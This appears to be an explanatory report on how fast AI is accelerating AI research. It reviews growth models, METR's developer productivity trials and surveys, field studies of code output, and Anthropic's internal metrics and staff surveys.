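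Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments differently, because some ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. They divided research compute by the compute used for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. By this measure, each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

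The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year puts research well above final training runs. A constant error wouldn't affect the estimate, because the method relies only on changes, but the ratio probably did change over a decade. The problem is worse in the second version, where the assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The first result isn't very stable either. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

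Researchers tend to emphasise compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which most AI researchers said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not speed up the field enormously.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think algorithmic progress could ease this bottleneck, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu reply that if a company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model, its next near-frontier experiment also has to be more ambitious, so the number it can run stays the same. Eth and Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing for ideas that researchers can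 test on small models.

Companies are much better placed than outsiders to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. More cheaply, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

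The other disputed quantity is how much additional research it takes to keep making progress. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the returns to software research. Put simply, r is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do. The pace then depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.4 times as much effort as the last, but AI can do twice as much research, so progress speeds up. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the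 last, so the time per doubling goes from 12 months to 24 and then 48. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

When progress and research effort have both grown steadily, forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson compared improvements in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. But counting researchers leaves out the compute used for experiments. If that compute grew faster than staff, total research effort grew faster than they assumed, and r is lower than their estimate.

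### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including some who work at METR, ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would keep getting faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it for anything from AI helping with research to AI doing all of it.

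Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find better ones. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

direct effect of algorithms on new improvements + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements) > 1

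Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by 0.4% directly and by 0.5% through better AI. The total is 0.9%, so new improvements grow more slowly than the stock of existing ones, and the percentage rate of progress falls. If better AI contributed 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.1% and the rate would rise.

AI can greatly speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. For example, it can double the rate of progress once, after which the rate may hold steady or fade. Even full automation doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu worked out when AI that perfectly replaces human researchers would produce explosive growth with a fixed amount of compute. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress must accelerate even with a constant number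 of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### The calibration

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of effective compute > 1

They set the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each grown about 3x a year. They used Epoch AI's data to estimate the last number at 6.5, which means that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. Acceleration would then be self-sustaining if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

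The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4x, or about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider 4x very likely an overestimate, and an uplift in labour raises total research effort by a smaller factor because research also needs compute. They concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

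This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for several estimates of algorithmic progress listed in the paper, assuming research effort still grows 3x a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (pretraining, large models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
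| 3.5x (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the threshold would be 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have recently grown much faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

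The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If all of the uplift had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would have been about 19% a point, above the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to have been rising, so the average probably understates the current gain.

### Ways an acceleration could fade

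Even if feedback exceeded the threshold for a while, it could later weaken. AI may improve some algorithms much faster than others. If training requires two processes and AI makes only one cheaper, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and further progress on the first makes little difference. Some improvements are also limited. In the paper's example, software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

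Better algorithms may need more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. In an extreme case, where new methods work only at ever larger scales, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still make no further progress until the company bought more chips. That would also undermine Cotra's simple split between algorithms and compute.

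The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at tasks that a computer can check, including many in AI research, but improving more slowly at other work in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all capabilities.

Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which buy chips for training and experiments. The economists say this is clearly already happening at individual companies, but they leave it out of the calibration, partly because they expect larger economic feedback loops to be slower. Progress could therefore keep accelerating as budgets grow, even if software feedback alone is too weak to sustain it.

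### After METR's assessment

In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors had described its calibration as very loose and a first draft, and had written that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. As of 22 November 2026, METR's list of *Notes* included no follow-up to the paper.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, but she did not recalculate the economists' condition.

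A rough estimate from the November figures puts the productivity gain per point probably still below the paper's threshold of 15%. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the newest internal model finished training in September or October. If Anthropic's models were improving by roughly 25 points a year, the two probably differ by more than five points. Allowing for the compute that research needs would lower the estimate further.

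The same gain could still exceed the 7% threshold that follows from faster algorithmic progress, so the question remains open. The paper's method for estimating the return to research also works only when progress is roughly steady, which it no longer seems to be at Anthropic. METR said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

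## Productivity experiments and staff surveys

The equations for automated research all depend on an estimate of how much faster AI makes researchers. This is hard to measure because nobody can do the same week's work both with and without AI. METR and others have run randomised trials, used work records to estimate how long a job would have taken without AI, and asked people for their own estimates. Almost all of the evidence is about programmers, whose work overlaps with AI research but leaves out much of what makes that research difficult.

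### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known result is that AI made experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial of 16 developers and the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged ten years old and over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

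Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field trials counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can inflate by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring only the time they took.

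The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those tasks took an estimated 19% longer than they would have without AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for that. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

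The developers' forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at about 0.6, both with AI and without. They knew which tasks were long and misjudged only how AI would affect the time they took. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

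The setting was close to the worst case for AI because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown doesn't show how AI affects programmers in late 2026. The study is more useful as evidence of how badly the developers misjudged their own speed. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

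### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, and ten of the original 16 returned. The following February, METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
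| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR still thinks that AI was helping, and by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that gained most were missing from the data. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance.

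In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 12 minutes on three of them and saves 10% on each of the other seven, reducing her total from 20 hours to 13.2, a saving of 34%. If she kept the first three tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

The first trial is a reason to doubt that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but this argument only requires them to recognize the extreme cases. One developer in the second trial avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 hours with AI, a difference that even a very poor judge of AI's usefulness should notice. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, though little can be said about its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing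 tasks and developers using deliberately high values, which raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the conclusion depends at least as much on the reasoning about missing tasks and on what developers told METR as on the measurements.

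METR has considered several other designs. It could assign whole people to work with or without AI, which would stop them from choosing tasks strategically but would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users. It could set everyone the same tasks, but the work would be less realistic. It could also run shorter trials and pay participants more. None of these solves the underlying problem that the more useful AI becomes, the more work is lost when people go without it. An AI company could order its own researchers to take part, but it would lose a lot of their work if its tools are as good as its staff believe.

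### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A cheaper approach is to look at work that people have already done with AI and estimate how long it would have taken them without it. In another note from February, by Amy Deng, METR (2026) applied this to 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and each day, Deng calculated:

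time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents were running. For the time without AI, GPT-4o condensed each transcript and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output. Deng told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up the agents, or fixing the agents' own trivial mistakes. If someone typed messages in 12 windows, or two hours, and GPT-5 estimated ten hours for the work, the factor for that day would be 5.

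The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The person with the highest result ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Deng could compare GPT-5's estimates with human ones in only 34 cases. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, which is close enough to distinguish 1x from 10x, but not 4x from 6x.

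Deng considers these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made her colleagues. GPT-5 usually gave longer times than the human estimators. It tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it estimated times for a general engineer, although METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Of eight finished pieces of work that one person reviewed, 3.5 were of this kind, making up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates from AI judges.

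The transcripts also leave out the work people do without AI. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, which makes her four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would have taken 16 hours of coding and four hours of meetings. She therefore does 20 hours of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. Even this figure may be too high, because it assumes that all 16 hours of coding were worth doing.

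The upper bound is soft because someone could gain even more from AI in work outside Claude Code, although Deng doubts that her colleagues did. When she asked several of them to estimate their own factors for a few days, every answer was lower than the AI judge's estimate from the transcripts. This suggests that an AI judge can overestimate how much AI helps people by more than they might themselves.

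### From code to finished software

Two large field studies from 2026 count what programmers produced rather than estimate how long the work would otherwise have taken. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer chose to measure output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company did not limit staff spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat it as an unusually favourable case.

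The company reached its target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues used records on 802 developers. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in total.

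This leaves a factor of about 1.4 that the company's developers shared regardless of when they adopted AI. Some of it could still be due to AI, because better models would have helped all users at once. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new Claude models but could not. When they tested an imaginary release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. But two stricter methods gave smaller effects of adoption, about 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant.

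People don't seem to have gamed the public target by, for example, splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. That fits the result of METR's first trial, which took place entirely in old, complicated projects.

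The extra code still needed checking. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1x while its number of reviewers grew 1.5x, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, but this is a crude test of quality that would miss problems that take a long time to appear.

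Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the code further, to finished software, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

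| What they counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3x |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Data on the same programmers could therefore be used to make AI look transformative, by quoting the first row, or disappointing, by quoting the last.

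Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that people still have to do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next at 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for the people who review and release it. If the two have equal weights, an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for combining compute and labour implies that even an infinite supply of code would raise output by only 26%. This is not the elasticity between research labour and compute, but the same reasoning applies to both.

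More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may take time to find them.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since a developer might put twice as much into each one. AI may also take over stages that people now do. The company that He and colleagues studied relieved its overworked reviewers largely by having AI do the reviewing. AI researchers don't need customers to download their experiments, so that last stage matters less to them, though they have other bottlenecks. Still, any company, including an AI company, can clearly produce much more code and get only slightly more of what it wanted the code for.

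### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

None of these programmers were developing frontier models. Before the autumn of 2026, the main evidence about people who do was what Anthropic's employees told the company. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, compared with 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

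Later surveys accompanied new models. They varied in size and in what they asked.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Productivity gain | 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20, heavy users | Productivity gain | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 15 put the chance below 50%, some only after follow-up; one gave no direct answer |
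| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130, in a Slack poll | Productivity gain | About 4x |

The productivity figures of 1.5x, 2x and 4x, and the 12x that staff reported in Slack polls that October, may not form a single trend. Heavy users probably gain more than other people, and the mean for Opus 4.5 was well above the median, which suggests that a few very high answers raised the mean a lot. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, not those they would have done without it, which would make their answers too high.

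Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied on the staff survey as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. In May 2026, METR published a critique, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, after seeing the survey questions, which Anthropic had not made public.

METR's most important objection was to the answer options. On the key question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the risk at 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people write in a number.

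The sample of sixteen people was also small. Even if it had been random and all sixteen had agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that agreement surprising. METR asked for a larger sample and for details of how long participants had used the model.

The wording might also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was a main input into ruling in or out "ASL-4", a level of danger in its safety policy, and put the key question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but following up only those answers can move the result only towards lower risk. One of the five never directly answered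 the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing any researcher, so the survey's main question would have missed the kind of speed-up forecasters most want to know about.

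### Asking the same question again

A survey with a constant bias can still measure change. If staff always overstate their productivity by 50%, a true rise from 1.2x to 2.4x will appear as a rise from 1.8x to 3.6x, which is also a doubling. This works only if the question and the kind of people who answer it stay the same.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased the value of their work. The median respondent estimated 2x for March 2026, recalled 1.3x for March 2025 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x figure relies on memory, but it is close to the 1.25x speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had at around that time. It therefore seems a fair record of what people thought, even though those developers were actually slower with AI.

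If people in 2026 still overstated their gains by the trial's factor of 1.5, the reported 2x would be an actual gain of about 1.3x, not far from the 1.22x that METR measured for the returning developers in its second trial. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, while the trial measured time.

Small differences in wording can change survey answers by a factor of two, which is more than the change respondents reported over a whole year. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4x and 2x, while a question about speed gave 3x.

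The bias may also change, for instance if people learn about earlier results. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking they were more accurate because they knew about its first trial, but they may instead have overcorrected. Another problem was that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

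METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or staff who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools. It also wants to survey the same respondents again to test whether their prediction of 2.5x for March 2027 matches what they report then.

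## What AI companies record about their own research

AI companies record how their research is done, including whether a person or an AI wrote each line of code and how many hours agents worked. These records avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own speed. But most count activity, and a company can greatly increase its activity without improving its models any faster.

### The share of code that AI writes

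In late 2024, Google reported that AI generated about 25% of its new code, and it later reported 50% and then 75%. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the share was above 80% by May 2026.

The percentage of code written by AI depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into its production codebase. Its leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's share of merged code at about 50%, and closer to 90% if the count included everything useful, such as scripts that someone runs once. Researchers write many such scripts for their experiments, so the broader count may be more relevant to research, although it is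 harder to measure.

The share also doesn't measure the total amount of code. A 75% share could mean that engineers write as much by hand as before and the company produces four times as much code, or that AI has replaced three quarters of what they used to type and the total is unchanged. The share must also level off as it approaches 100%. A rise from 80% to 90% halves the part that people write, but it looks like a slowdown on a chart.

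Anthropic's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reported that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 20% of that, they were writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe given that one employee mentioned not having written any code for about five months. If people wrote only as much as in 2024, AI's share would be 87.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't credit Claude with all the code Claude writes, and that the code not credited to Claude includes some that other software generates automatically. AI's true share was therefore probably well above 80%.

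AI can write a very high share of a company's code and have only a modest effect on its research. In August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code at Anthropic, but the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### Code merged per contributor

Anthropic also measures how much code each contributor merges. The amount barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The first three values below are from a July note by METR, and the last is from Anthropic's October prospectus.

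| Quarter | Code per person per day, relative to 2024 or earlier |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 45x |

Output rose by about 40% from the first quarter to the second, then by more than 460% in the third, which is suspiciously large. The prospectus figure may be based on a different way of counting code or engineers, so the 45x should not be treated as a continuation of the earlier series without more detail.

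Anthropic describes the 8x figure as the output of a "typical" engineer, but it is an average across everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few people who each run dozens of agents could account for much of it. The average would also rise if people who rarely code stopped contributing.

Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not amount to four years of extra research.

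Code output has also risen sharply outside the AI companies. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that a large rise in commits led to few extra software releases, which is a good reason to discount this growth heavily. Anthropic itself thinks the 8x figure almost certainly overstates its productivity gain.

### What an eightfold rise implies

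Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July note, still thinks the 8x is informative. He argues that it implies a labour uplift of more than 2x, even if AI speeds up only coding. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. He assumes that a line of new code is as good and as concise as a line of old code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the result is simple:

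labour uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. One half is roughly the median of the values that people told Kwa were reasonable, and he says he is substantially uncertain about it. With the same M, the uplift falls to exactly 2x if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and to about 1.7x if they spent a quarter.

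This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values and found that they hardly changed the answer, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding once AI makes it faster. AI must then have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code in less time, and they have many hours left for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the 8x.

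But Kwa explains that they cancel only by coincidence. The answer is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of e), which is close to 8. The next table applies his formulas to both 8x and the prospectus's 45x, with β set to one half.

| σ | Uplift at 8x | Time spent coding | Uplift at 45x | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7x | 17% | 3.7x | 4% |
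| 1 | 2.8x | 50% | 6.7x | 50% |
| 2 | 2.9x | 83% | 12x | 96% |

At 45x, the uplift could be anywhere from under 4x to 12x, depending on σ, which nobody outside Anthropic has measured. The 12x matches what the company's staff reported in October, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how much of their time researchers now spend on code. If they still spend about half, σ is close to 1.

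AI probably speeds up some code more than other code, so Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps much less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment, than with low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of coding time, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding about 23x and high-stakes coding 2.8x to produce the 8x, and the uplift would fall to about 2.5x. The uplift is between 2.3x and 2.7x across the mixes of code that Kwa considers plausible.

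### What would break the argument

The most obvious problem is that AI writes longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Kwa's rough central estimate is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would mean that real output rose about 4.4x. With that figure, the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

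Kwa doubts that the problem is much worse than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5x, so the switch from human to AI authors can't explain most of the later growth to 8x. The argument is fair, but it would fail if newer models wrote longer code than older ones. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

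Another possibility is that much of the code has little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have built a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redone all of a project's statistics for a single check. His model accounts for people writing some low-value code when code takes less time to write. But it is inaccurate if they write more than is worth their time, for example because coding with AI is fun. This is plausible because developers in METR's first trial kept choosing to use AI when it was slowing them down.

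Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, thinks these problems together could defeat the argument. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the 8x shrinks to roughly 2.5x. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush still finds a 2x uplift plausible, but he objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single measure.

Anthropic also employs many engineers who work on products. Code for a new feature in Claude Code counts towards the 8x but doesn't directly improve the next model. If product engineers gained more from AI than researchers did, the average overstates the researchers' gain.

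Kwa's estimate could also be too low. He assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. By mid-2026, many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, also believed that Claude's code had gone from somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 to about as good.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x for coding agents alone. This seems reasonable for the second quarter of 2026, but Rush's example shows that the true figure could easily be below 2x.

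An uplift of this size is consistent with Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8x makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5x.

### The R&D Automation Index

Counting code doesn't capture most of what researchers do besides programming. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates many kinds of R&D task by how much of the work Claude does. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

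In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new data filter improves training. At AL3, she would tell Claude which experiments to run, check each result and decide what to try next. At AL4, she would ask Claude the question and review the finished comparison. At AL5, Claude would identify the filter as worth testing, run the comparison and put the filter into use.

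Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, so about two thirds was at the collaboration level. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

The share of tasks above a threshold can rise very quickly even when automation is increasing steadily, so the rise from 1% to 26% need not mean a 26-fold increase in automation. Suppose that the degree of automation varies across tasks in a bell curve, and that the whole curve moves up at a constant pace. If the share above the threshold rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it will reach about 85% after another six months and more than 99% six months after that. The share would rise sharply and then level off, although the pace of automation had stayed the same. Real tasks need not follow a bell curve, but any similar distribution would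 have this effect.

The index also does not measure time saved. Suppose that the percentages reflect how researchers divided their time before AI, and that the work Claude leads now takes people no time. If collaboration saves no time, the formula for partial automation gives an overall speed-up of about 1.35x. If collaboration makes work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2.4x, and if it makes work five times as fast, 4.4x. The overall speed-up therefore depends mostly on how much time collaboration saves.

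Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. A model could overrate AI's role, but if it does so by the same amount each time, the increase is still real. A bigger worry is that the documents may have changed. Agents leave detailed written records of their work, while a conversation between two researchers may leave none. As agents do more, their work could therefore take up a growing share of the evidence even if it became no more important.

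The definition of AI R&D matters too, because not all of it is meant to make models more capable. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D. It used about 12% of the computing power for R&D that AI was driving. By this rough measure, safety work used AI more than other research did.

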